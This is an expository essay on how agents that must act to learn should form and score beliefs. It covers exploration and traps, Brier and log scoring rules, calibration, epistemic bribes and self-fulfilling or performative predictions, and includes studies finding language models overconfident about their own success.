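# How an agent that must act to learn can tell which of its beliefs are true and worth having

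## What changes when an agent can learn only by acting?

In decision theory and the theory of learning machines, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Textbook accounts of how an agent should form its beliefs usually start with evidence the agent already has, which it uses to revise what it believes. But agents can learn much of what they want to know only by acting. A patient finds out how a drug affects her by taking it, and a shopkeeper finds out what customers will pay by setting a price. These actions also have effects besides providing information. The drug stays in the patient's body whatever she learns from it, and customers who have seen a low price may refuse a higher one later.

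People in several fields study agents that can learn only by acting. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask what such an agent ought to believe, and decision theorists ask what it ought to do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, build such agents and prove theorems about them.

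### Watching and acting

Astronomy is a clear case of learning without interference. OpenStax's *The Nature of Science* compares an astronomer to a detective who arrives after the crime, because the events she sees have already happened and she cannot change them. During the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, observers on Arthur Eddington's two expeditions found that the Sun deflects light, as Einstein's general theory of relativity entails. Their choice of where to set up their instruments affected how much evidence they could collect, but not how the Sun bent the light.

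In *Re-Assessing the Experiment/Observation-Divide*, Boge (2024) calls data collection an experiment if the investigator manipulates the state of the thing she studies, and a field observation if she doesn't. Astronomers have only field observation, since nobody can prepare a black hole and see how it responds.

Experiment gives an investigator more control and usually better evidence about what causes what, but the manipulation can distort the result. Boge's main example comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, where researchers dimmed the lights step by step to measure the effect on output. Output did not start to fall until the room was about as dark as a moonlit night. Later analysts attributed this to the attention the researchers had given the workers to secure their cooperation, which raised motivation enough to make up for the dark. Much of what the researchers measured was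 therefore the effect of their own study rather than of the lighting.

An agent's choices and beliefs can be part of the world it is trying to learn about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about reasoning agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and nothing inside the game depends on what he thinks of it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she has to get facts about her own choices and beliefs right too. In the paper's example, someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate in that case, however good the mapmaker's information.

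Most cases are milder, and there is no sharp line between learning and acting. Carr (2025) points out in *Interventions in inquiry* that people gather some evidence in everything they do. When she ate tacos, for example, she gathered evidence that the salsa had not gone bad. The agents that raise special problems are those that can get some evidence only by acting.

### The forager, and how credences change

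A forager has 20 meals left to plan for. Each meal of a familiar food is worth 1 unit to her. An unfamiliar mushroom, just as plentiful, grows nearby. It is one of three kinds, and she would learn which by eating one meal of it.

| Kind of mushroom | Her probability for it | Worth of each meal of it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing | 0.2 | 2 | She can go on eating it |
| Useless but harmless | 0.5 | 0 | She can go back to the familiar food |
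| Deadly | 0.3 | 0 | Nothing, for all the meals that were left |

The figures in the second column are credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them should add up to 1, as the forager's do.

Evidence changes credences by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

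P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e).

The new credence in a hypothesis is the old credence multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, divided by how probable the evidence was overall. Suppose the forager sees a deer eat one of the mushrooms and finds it healthy the next day. She is sure that a deer would stay healthy after eating a nourishing or useless mushroom, and she thinks it would stay healthy one time in three after eating one that is deadly to her. Before she looked, the probability of a healthy deer was 0.2 + 0.5 + (0.3 × 1/3) = 0.8. Her new credences are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for nourishing, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for useless and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for deadly. If she had been certain that a deadly mushroom would kill the deer, her credence in "deadly" would have dropped to zero and the other two would have grown in proportion until they summed to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia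 of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these two steps zeroing and rescaling.

A forager can learn from a deer of this sort as an astronomer learns from the sky, by watching and without giving anything up, but no deer comes by in the case described in the table.

Bayes' rule does not determine an agent's starting credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that fit together, while objective Bayesians want them free of bias, which on one view means spreading them evenly unless there is a reason not to. On that view, a forager with no information would assign a credence of one third to each of the three kinds. The dispute matters more for her than for astronomers, who receive the same light from the sky whatever they believe. If she starts out nearly sure that the mushroom is deadly, she will leave it alone and never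 get the evidence that could change her mind.

### From single choices to policies

Decision theorists use expected utility to choose among acts whose results are uncertain. Utility measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. At the forager's last meal, when nothing she learns can matter any more, the mushroom has an expected utility of (0.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.4 and the familiar food has an expected utility of 1, so she should eat the familiar food.

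At the first meal, that sum leaves too much out, because what she discovers then can change what she eats at the other 19, and if the mushroom is deadly she will never eat them. So she needs to evaluate a whole policy, a rule that gives the agent's action after each possible history of actions and observations. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define it a little more generally, so that a policy may also give probabilities over actions. "Always eat the familiar food" is a policy. So is "eat the mushroom first, keep eating it if it nourishes, and otherwise go back to the familiar food". The second leads to different behaviour depending on what the first meal reveals, but it is still one fixed rule, which the forager could write down before she eats anything.

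Those two policies differ in whether the forager explores, which means taking an action in order to learn from it. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best given her current beliefs. Since the mushroom is the worse bet as a meal, her only good reason to eat it at the start would be to find out what it is.

The standard model of this choice is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one arm yields 1 unit with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and the agent does not know which is which. To find out, it has to try both arms for a while, and it loses a third of a unit on average each time it pulls the worse one. It loses nothing beyond that, because every pull starts from the same position. Demski and Garrabrant note that exploration may be the only source of data about some actions, so an agent that never pulls an arm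 may have no data about it.

### Traps

The mushroom differs from a bandit's arm in the last row of the table. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the states it could reach before. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming an ergodic environment, in which a suitable policy can lead from every state to every other with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues observe that such an environment poses no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

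*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a very simple trap. An agent has two actions, a and b. It receives 1 unit each time it takes a, but if it ever takes b, it moves to a second state where it receives 0 for ever, whatever it does. Another environment is the same except that a and b are swapped, and the agent does not know which of the two it is in. Its first action will reveal this, but in one of the environments that action will also trap it. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it has an even chance of being trapped in either environment. Once it is trapped, its shortfall against the best policy grows by 1 unit with every step, and it can do nothing to stop this.

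An agent can avoid fatal mistakes only if it knows something beforehand, and most learning methods with proven guarantees don't use prior knowledge for this purpose. According to Kosoy, they either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes in training. Neither approach is suitable for performing surgery or steering a spaceship, unless the agent can train in a simulation instead.

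The forager's initial belief that the mushroom is deadly with probability 0.3 could itself be wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents on a "trap bandit", a two-armed problem with a possible catastrophe. The experiments vary the true probability of a risky world relative to the probability a Bayesian agent initially assigns to it. In an ordinary bandit, an agent with a badly chosen initial probability wastes some pulls before correcting it, but in a trap bandit the agent may not survive long enough to do so.

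### Four questions about one belief

Four questions about the beliefs of an agent like the forager are easy to confuse: whether a belief is accurate, whether the agent made it true, whether it is worth having, and whether it is worth testing.

A credence's accuracy is its closeness to the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A scoring rule is a formula that turns this closeness into a penalty or a reward. Suppose the mushroom is nourishing. The forager's credence of 0.2 that it is nourishing is then far from the truth, and a reckless companion who feels 90% sure, on no evidence, is much more accurate. A reasonable credence can therefore be far from an accurate one. The companion's luck does not make him the better judge, and one case will seldom show who reasons well.

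If the forager is confident that the mushroom will never feed her, she keeps to familiar food, and her belief comes true. It would have come true even if the mushroom were nourishing, so its accuracy is no evidence of what the mushroom is like. Carr distinguishes two ways of ending up with true beliefs, discovering truths and creating them, and calls an act an intervention into a question if it changes the objective chances of the question's answers. Eating the mushroom is an intervention into the question "What will I eat today?" but not into "Which kind of mushroom is this?", because the mushroom's kind was settled before she touched it. For the second question, eating the mushroom is purely an observation, but it can still harm her.

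Many accurate beliefs are worth very little, even when nobody acted to make them true. The forager could correctly count the gills under the mushroom's cap. Carr reports that philosophers who write about inquiry commonly hold that such truths do not all count equally, and that their stock examples are the number of blades of grass and the contents of phonebooks. As long as the forager is only deciding what to eat, a belief matters to her only if it would change her choice. If she could learn that the mushroom is nourishing without having to test it, she would switch to it, and her 20 meals would be worth 40 units instead of 20. But if she had already been reliably told that it is not nourishing, she would gain nothing by learning whether it is useless or deadly, because she would eat the familiar food either way.

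A belief can be worth having even when a particular test of it is not worth running. Whether the mushroom is nourishing is the most useful thing the forager could know about it, however she finds out, but what she stands to lose depends on the test. Seeing that a deer had eaten the mushroom and stayed healthy would give her part of the answer at no risk. She could get the whole answer by eating it herself, but she would lose one familiar meal if it turned out useless and all 20 if it turned out deadly. To decide whether to eat it, she has to weigh those losses, each by its probability, against what a nourishing mushroom would add over the remaining meals.

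## How can an agent score its own predictions?

The forager gave the mushroom a 0.2 probability of being nourishing, 0.5 of being useless and 0.3 of being deadly. Suppose it turns out to be useless. She thought this was the most likely outcome but gave it only an even chance, so it would be odd to call her prediction simply right or wrong. A scoring rule assigns a number to how close her prediction was to the outcome.

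### Two scoring rules

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 or 0), squares it, and adds up the squares. The forager's penalty is

(0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the credence in the option that turned out true. The other credences don't affect it. Her score is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Under both rules, zero is perfect and lower is better. For comparison, the table includes a person who knows nothing and gives each kind a credence of one third.

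| The mushroom is | Brier, forager | Brier, even split | Log, forager | Log, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Useless | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Deadly | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The forager scores better than an even split only if the mushroom is useless. Weighting the rows by her own credences, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.62, a little better than the even split's 0.67.

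The two rules can rank forecasters differently. A forecaster who put 0.48 on nourishing, 0.52 on useless and nothing on deadly would get a better log score than the forager (0.65 against 0.69) but a worse Brier score (0.46 against 0.38). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the rules can continue to rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data comes in, so the choice of rule has to suit the use. The log score penalizes misplaced near-certainty far more heavily. Its penalty is 4.6 for a forecaster who gave 1% to what happened and 6.9 for one who gave 0.1%, with no upper limit, while the Brier score is nearly the same for both.

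An agent's score also depends on which propositions go into the sum. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) imagine two weather forecasters. Ankita expects one storm in the week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain. The storm comes on Thursday. If each day's forecast is scored separately, Ankita's squared errors add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so he scores better even though only she foresaw the storm. Scoring a full set of exclusive outcomes fixes this. With "storm on Wednesday", "storm on Thursday" and "no storm" as the options, Ankita still gets 1.125, but Bojan gets 2.

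For a yes-or-no question, many researchers score only the credence in "yes", which halves the Brier penalty. The rest of this section uses that scale for such questions. On it, a person who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

### Why the rule should reward honesty

Suppose the forager's credence in a proposition is p, and she considers stating x instead. Her expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
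= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only when x = p, so she expects the best score when she states exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this feature is called strictly proper, and the log score is another example. The derivation assumes that p stays the same whatever she states. That assumption fails when the belief itself alters the outcome.

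Some natural-looking rules give a forecaster a reason to misreport her credences. The linear score, for example, is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forager states her real credences, she expects a score of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. If she declares the mushroom certainly useless, she expects 0.5. She therefore expects to do better by exaggerating her best guess and erasing her 0.3 for "deadly", which is the number she most needs to keep. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the general point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the linear score encourages forecasters to overstate whatever they find most probable.

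An improper scoring rule can mislead an agent even when it scores itself in private and has nobody to deceive. David Lewis argued that anyone who trusts a method for forming beliefs should switch to a rival if, by the method's own estimates, the rival is more accurate. An agent that measured accuracy with the linear score would move from 0.5 to certainty without any new evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality rules out every improper measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out James Joyce's argument that it does. He claims that, for any coherent set of credences, some body of evidence makes it the only reasonable set to hold. A measure that ranked another set at least as high would permit the agent to switch to that set, so it must be wrong. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*,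 deny that every coherent set can be reasonable. For example, being certain that no one has any beliefs is coherent, but nobody could reasonably be certain of it.

Blackwell and Drucker also describe an agent who makes a mistake when updating. Suppose the forager should have lowered her credence in "deadly" to 0.125 after seeing the healthy deer, but carelessly stopped at 0.2. When she notices, she ought to correct it. But if she measures accuracy with a strictly proper rule, then at 0.2 she expects moving to 0.125 to make her less accurate. One reply is that noticing the mistake gives her new evidence, on which she can update as usual. Blackwell and Drucker answer that she would need to have already had credences about how to treat her own mistakes, and they see no reason why she must have had them. Their case bears on what a rational agent may value, but it gives no reason to grade a forecasting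 record with a rule that rewards exaggeration.

### Calibration and informativeness

An agent can also check its calibration over many predictions, which is how closely its stated credences match the observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 70% claims come true about 70% of the time. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without knowing much. If 30 of every 100 mushrooms in a wood are deadly, a forecaster who says "30%" about each of them is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between two mushrooms. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about weather forecasts that repeat the historical average for the date. They say a forecaster should make her forecasts as concentrated as she can while keeping them calibrated.

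Suppose 40 of the 100 mushrooms have a ring on the stem, and 24 of those are deadly, as are 6 of the 60 without a ring. Three forecasters each give a probability that each mushroom is deadly.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every mushroom | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 with a ring, 0.1 without | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 with a ring, 0.4 without | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

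The columns come from a decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel review, in which the average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty in the outcomes (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the event's frequency when that probability is stated. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall rate.

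The forecaster in the bottom row has the worst score of the three, although she knows as much as the one above her. Anyone with her past results could correct her forecasts by reading 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.4 as 0.1. No such correction would make the forecasts of someone who always says 0.3 useful.

### From credence to belief

People also believe things outright, and treat them as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule for when to do so. Let a true belief be worth R, let a false one cost W, and let suspending judgement be worth nothing. An agent with credence p expects to get pR − (1 − p)W from believing, which is more than zero exactly when

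p > W/(R + W).

If R is 2 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.6, and an agent with a credence of 0.65 should believe. If R is 1 and W is 2, the threshold is about 0.67, and an agent with the same credence should suspend judgement. Two people can therefore share all their evidence and credences and still reasonably differ in what they believe, because one gives more weight to avoiding error relative to believing truths. If a question matters more, so that both R and W are ten times larger, the threshold does not change.

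This threshold is closely linked to the Brier score, a link that Gneiting and Raftery trace to work by Mark Schervish. Suppose an agent with credence x either believes or suspends at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with W = t and R = 1 − t. If the proposition is true, the agent misses out on 1 − t at every threshold above x, for a total of (1 − x)²/2. If it is false, the agent loses t at every threshold below x, for a total of x²/2. These totals are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score measures how well a credence would serve an agent whose threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits an agent for whom the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk matters.

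Outright belief loses information. If the threshold for belief is 0.6, the forager should believe that the mushroom is not nourishing (credence 0.8) and that it is not deadly (0.7). Together these beliefs entail that it is useless, but her credence in that is only 0.5, so she should suspend judgement on it. If she planned her meals around the belief that the mushroom is not deadly, she would ignore the 30% chance that it is. She is better off using her credences to decide what to do.

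### How well do AI systems predict their own success?

Language models can state probabilities, so researchers can score them in the same way. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026, before its main attempts, the model stated a probability of success for each. The researchers later removed eight problems that already had solutions and five with flawed statements, leaving 87. They required solutions to have formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, though some of those proofs take geometric facts as given.

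The model's average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time. The forecasts still carried information, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had put at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. Like the forecaster who said 0.9 and 0.4, it ranked the problems usefully but gave probabilities that were far too high.

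The design leaves out every problem that the model rated below 0.5, so we can't tell from it whether the model's pessimistic forecasts are any better. But excluding problems based on their forecasts can't by itself explain the overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster's 60% claims should come true 60% of the time even if she makes no others.

Models do better at predicting whether an answer they have just given is correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and scored their confidence, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score anyone can get by guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the conjecture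 study, because the questions differ so much in difficulty.

On longer tasks, models are again overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models, then had each model inspect the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. The estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating lowered their estimates. For one model, though, it lowered them about equally for good and bad code, and a simple statistical rescaling against known results improved its calibration more. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks, and all of them overestimated, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

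Good credences don't guarantee good decisions about when to commit. Under the threshold rule, an agent should withhold more answers as W, the penalty for a wrong answer, rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised this penalty on three question sets. The models stated their confidence as informatively as before but failed to use it to abstain.

Feedback can improve an agent's forecasts about itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a language agent whose training rewarded it for confidence that matched the outcomes of its tasks. It learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The positive results come from two text-based environments, where the trainer can see the result of every attempt.

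### Predictions that never get a score

An agent that must act to learn often has no result to score. For example, two foragers may agree about every food they have eaten but disagree about a mushroom, with one giving it a 10% chance of being deadly and the other 90%. If neither ever eats it or sees anything else eat it, their records will stay identical. A strictly proper scoring rule gives neither of them a reason to prefer one probability to another, because it can't score a prediction without a result.

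An agent can't judge its prediction about one thing by how well it has predicted others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others. An agent that acts chooses many of its own situations, so its average score depends partly on those choices. A forager who has eaten the same roots for twenty years can predict each dinner almost perfectly. Her record is evidence about her predictions for mushrooms only if whatever made her right about roots also holds for mushrooms, and she can't check that by eating more roots.

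Trying new foods would broaden the record, but a forager killed by one can't record the result. Suppose one new food in ten is deadly, and a hundred foragers each set out to try thirty of them, confidently predicting each time that the next one is safe. About 96 will die along the way. The four or so survivors will each have been right all thirty times.

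## Is a prediction correct if it made itself true?

A strictly proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, and some forecasts do. A person who expects a sleepless night may lie awake worrying about it, and a newspaper that predicts a fuel shortage may prompt its readers to fill their tanks.

Let f(x) be the chance of an event once someone has predicted it with probability x. The predictor's expected Brier penalty is then

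(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)).

The first part is the squared gap between the prediction, x, and the chance that results from it, f(x). The second is the uncertainty left in the outcome. A predictor who affects the event can reduce either. A prediction with no gap, so that x = f(x), is self-consistent. Such an x is a fixed point of f.

### Bob at the chasm

In *Epistemic Decision Theory*, Hilary Greaves (2013) describes Bob, who is trying to find the courage to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. If he is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance.

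Every credence Bob could have is therefore calibrated, but some have lower expected penalties than others. With credence x, Bob expects

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at both 0 and 1. If he chooses a credence for the accuracy it will bring, he should be certain. Accuracy gives him no reason to be certain of crossing rather than certain of falling, although one of these gets him to the other side and the other kills him if he jumps. The log score doesn't help, because it is also zero at both ends.

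Greaves is torn about what credence Bob should have. Only certainty guarantees that his credence will perfectly match the truth, but any credence he adopts will match his chance of success.

### Emily's bribe

In Greaves's other main case, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she trusts what she sees and is certain the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, but if she becomes certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

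| Emily's credences | Penalty for the child on the grass | Penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the child she sees, 0.5 for each of the others | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 for the child she sees, 1 for each of the others | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She can more than halve her penalty by denying that the child she sees is there. Partial denial helps too. If her credence in the visible child is x and she matches her other credences to the resulting chances, her expected total penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which keeps falling as x goes from 1 to 0. Philosophers call such an offer an epistemic bribe. With these scores, accepting it lowers her expected penalty whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children.

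Greaves uses the case against accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that the rules of rational belief are means to it. She argues that the bribe would make Emily more accurate overall, that accuracy-first epistemology has to count that gain, and that Emily would still be irrational to take the bribe. Her critics each deny a different one of these claims. Greaves concludes that accuracy-first epistemology can't capture the ordinary idea of rational belief, though she admits that intuitions about the case are divided.

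### Judging the state or the act

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, deny that a belief becomes more rational by making itself true. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man picks up margarine instead of the butter on his list, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective has written "butter", she should change her notes. Desires are like the list in that a mismatch calls for a change in the world, which is called a world-to-mind direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so a mismatch calls for a change in the belief.

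Konek and Levinstein judge the act of adopting a credence by its effects, and the state of having it by how well it fits the world. If Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to become certain that the child she can see isn't there, because the other ten children are then sure to come out. But this puts her in a bad state. Her penalty is 1, while a person certain of all eleven children would have a penalty of 0. She can't move to that better state, because the others become less likely to come out as soon as she believes in the visible child again. Konek and Levinstein still consider her state irrational, because on her evidence she ought to prefer another.

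This test needs an additional principle, because a bribed Emily who consulted only her own credences would expect a penalty of zero. She is certain of everything, including that the lawn is empty. Konek and Levinstein therefore add Deference to Chance: if she knows the objective chances and they conflict with her credences, she should use the chances to estimate how accurate a state is. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, since someone could design a bribe that rewarded false beliefs about the chances themselves.

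Every credence passes their test in Bob's case. If he has good reason to be confident, the reason is practical, of the kind William James had in mind in 1896 when he wrote about faith that makes itself true. In another of Greaves's cases, Alice's insecure boss will promote her with a chance of 1 − x if her credence in promotion is x, so only a credence of 0.5 passes. Konek and Levinstein also consider a harsher boss, who is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to otherwise. No credence passes then, just as no map could be accurate if road builders planned to do the opposite of whatever it showed. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and say the fault lies with the world.

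To explain how their view can still treat accuracy as a goal, they compare it to giving presents. A man could guarantee that his partner wants her present by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. But he would be a better giver of presents if he tried to find out what she wants, even if he sometimes got it wrong. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future*, instead describes a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value, who knows that the new one will lose value once he buys it. The causes of a car's price are not what makes it valuable, but a trader who ignored them would be bad at his job. In the same way, an agent whose aim was to acquire accuracy ought to consider how adopting a belief would affect that belief's accuracy.

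Both comparisons are fair, but they concern different goals. Konek and Levinstein's agent wants her beliefs to fit a world she has not arranged for the purpose, which is a narrower goal than having accurate beliefs. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives an example in which the narrower goal can leave you with less accurate beliefs. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Before you heard this, your credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim being true, was 0.5. If you follow Bayes' rule, you will move to 0.5, where the expected penalty for inaccuracy is 0.25. If you instead choose the credence that will be most accurate once you adopt it, you will move to 0 or 1, where the expected penalty is zero.

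Carr keeps Bayes' rule but rejects choosing credences for their effects. Philosophers had defended Bayes' rule, and the rule that credences should fit together as probabilities, by arguing that believers who follow these rules get closest to the truth. Carr argues that this defence no longer works as it stands if the effects of credences are excluded, so its supporters need to find another.

*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* argues that Emily would be irrational because she would be sure the lawn was empty while having the experience of seeing a child on it, not because of what her belief would bring about. She would be just as irrational if the truths she got in return had been settled long before. The essay compares her with someone who has a device, imagined by David Christensen, that replaces his beliefs about fish with an expert's. Using the device seems acceptable, even if he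 loses a few true beliefs in exchange for many new ones. If the essay is right, Konek and Levinstein reach the correct verdict about Emily for the wrong reason.

### Is the bribe really more accurate?

Joyce and Weatherson deny that the bribe makes Emily more accurate. They want to score a full set of exclusive outcomes, as they do for weather forecasts, whereas the totals of 2.5 and 1 come from scoring eleven separate propositions. Each of the eleven children may be outside or not, which gives 2,048 combinations. Honest Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 that include the child she sees, for a penalty of about 0.999. Bribed Emily gives credence 1 to a false combination and 0 to the true one, for a penalty of 2, the worst possible.

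Joyce and Weatherson prove that the honest state also wins under many other scoring rules, but they acknowledge that their proof covers only bribes that require certainty in a completely specific falsehood. In their example, someone rightly has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain, and she will know it. Even when she is scored on all four combinations of the propositions' truth values, her expected penalty drops from 0.59 to 0.18.

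Emily can also take a smaller bribe. If she lowers her credence that the visible child is there only to 0.5, each of the other children has a 0.75 chance of coming out, and she can set her credence that each will do so to 0.75. Her expected penalty over all 2,048 combinations is then about 0.995, slightly lower than the 0.999 she would expect if she were honest. The gain is tiny, but it means that honesty isn't her most accurate choice even when every combination is scored.

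Marxen describes another reply, which Joyce gave in 2018. On this view, a more accurate state counts against the honest one only if it is ratifiable, meaning that once the agent was in it, no other state would be more accurate. The bribed state isn't ratifiable, because after taking the bribe Emily would be more accurate if she were certain of all eleven children. Joyce connects this with what credences are for. Emily couldn't rely on her certainty that the lawn was empty when deciding whether to shut her eyes and kick a football across it.

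### Everyday cases

Marxen accepts that ratifiability deals with Emily but argues that it fails in ordinary life. In one of his examples, Friedrich knows from his records that about 40% of his working days are terrible. He also knows that whenever he is certain a day will be terrible, he gets depressed and it is. To simplify slightly, suppose the chance of a terrible day is 0.4 unless he is certain of one. A credence of 0.4 then has an expected penalty of 0.24, and certainty has a penalty of zero. Certainty is also ratifiable, since once Friedrich has it, no other credence could be more accurate. If he must maximize accuracy, even with Joyce's condition added, he must therefore be certain of a terrible day although his records support 0.4. Konek and Levinstein's test is slightly better because it permits 0.4, but it also permits certainty.

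Richard Pettigrew, another defender of accuracy-first epistemology, denies that Emily would be irrational to take the bribe. He thinks she only seems irrational because people judge beliefs by whether they fit the evidence, a rule of thumb that is reliable except in bizarre cases. Marxen answers that Friedrich's case is not bizarre, and lists many more like it. A teacher who was sure she would miss tomorrow's class would email her students to cancel it, and so would miss it. A man who was sure he would never use his new toothbrush again would throw it away.

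The toothbrush is a weaker example than Friedrich's day. A man who becomes sure he won't use his toothbrush and throws it away has more or less decided to throw it away, and people don't usually need evidence about their own decisions before they make them. Friedrich isn't deciding to have a terrible day, so his case is hard to dismiss. Marxen thinks such cases show that rational belief does not aim at acquiring accuracy.

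### Predictions that other people read

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that change the data on which they are later judged. For instance, if a lender predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a predictive model stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, and optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that result from its own use. A lender who keeps retraining on fresh data may settle on a model that is stable but not optimal.

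Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If she publishes a figure below 50%, depositors ignore it and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If she publishes 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be correct once published. The 99% forecast minimizes her expected Brier penalty, at about 0.01 compared with 0.09 for the 10% forecast, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would publish 99% and start the run.

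She would at least be stating the true chance. When the public reacts gradually, a scoring rule can reward her for stating something false. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.5x, where x is her forecast.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Squared gap | Uncertainty in the outcome | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
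| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 20%, but she gets the lowest penalty by saying that the bank can't fail, even though it would then have a 10% chance of failing. Her reassurance makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers her penalty by more than her error about the chance raises it. Under the log score she wouldn't say zero, because her penalty would be infinite if the bank failed. She would say about 5%, and the chance would then be nearly 13%.

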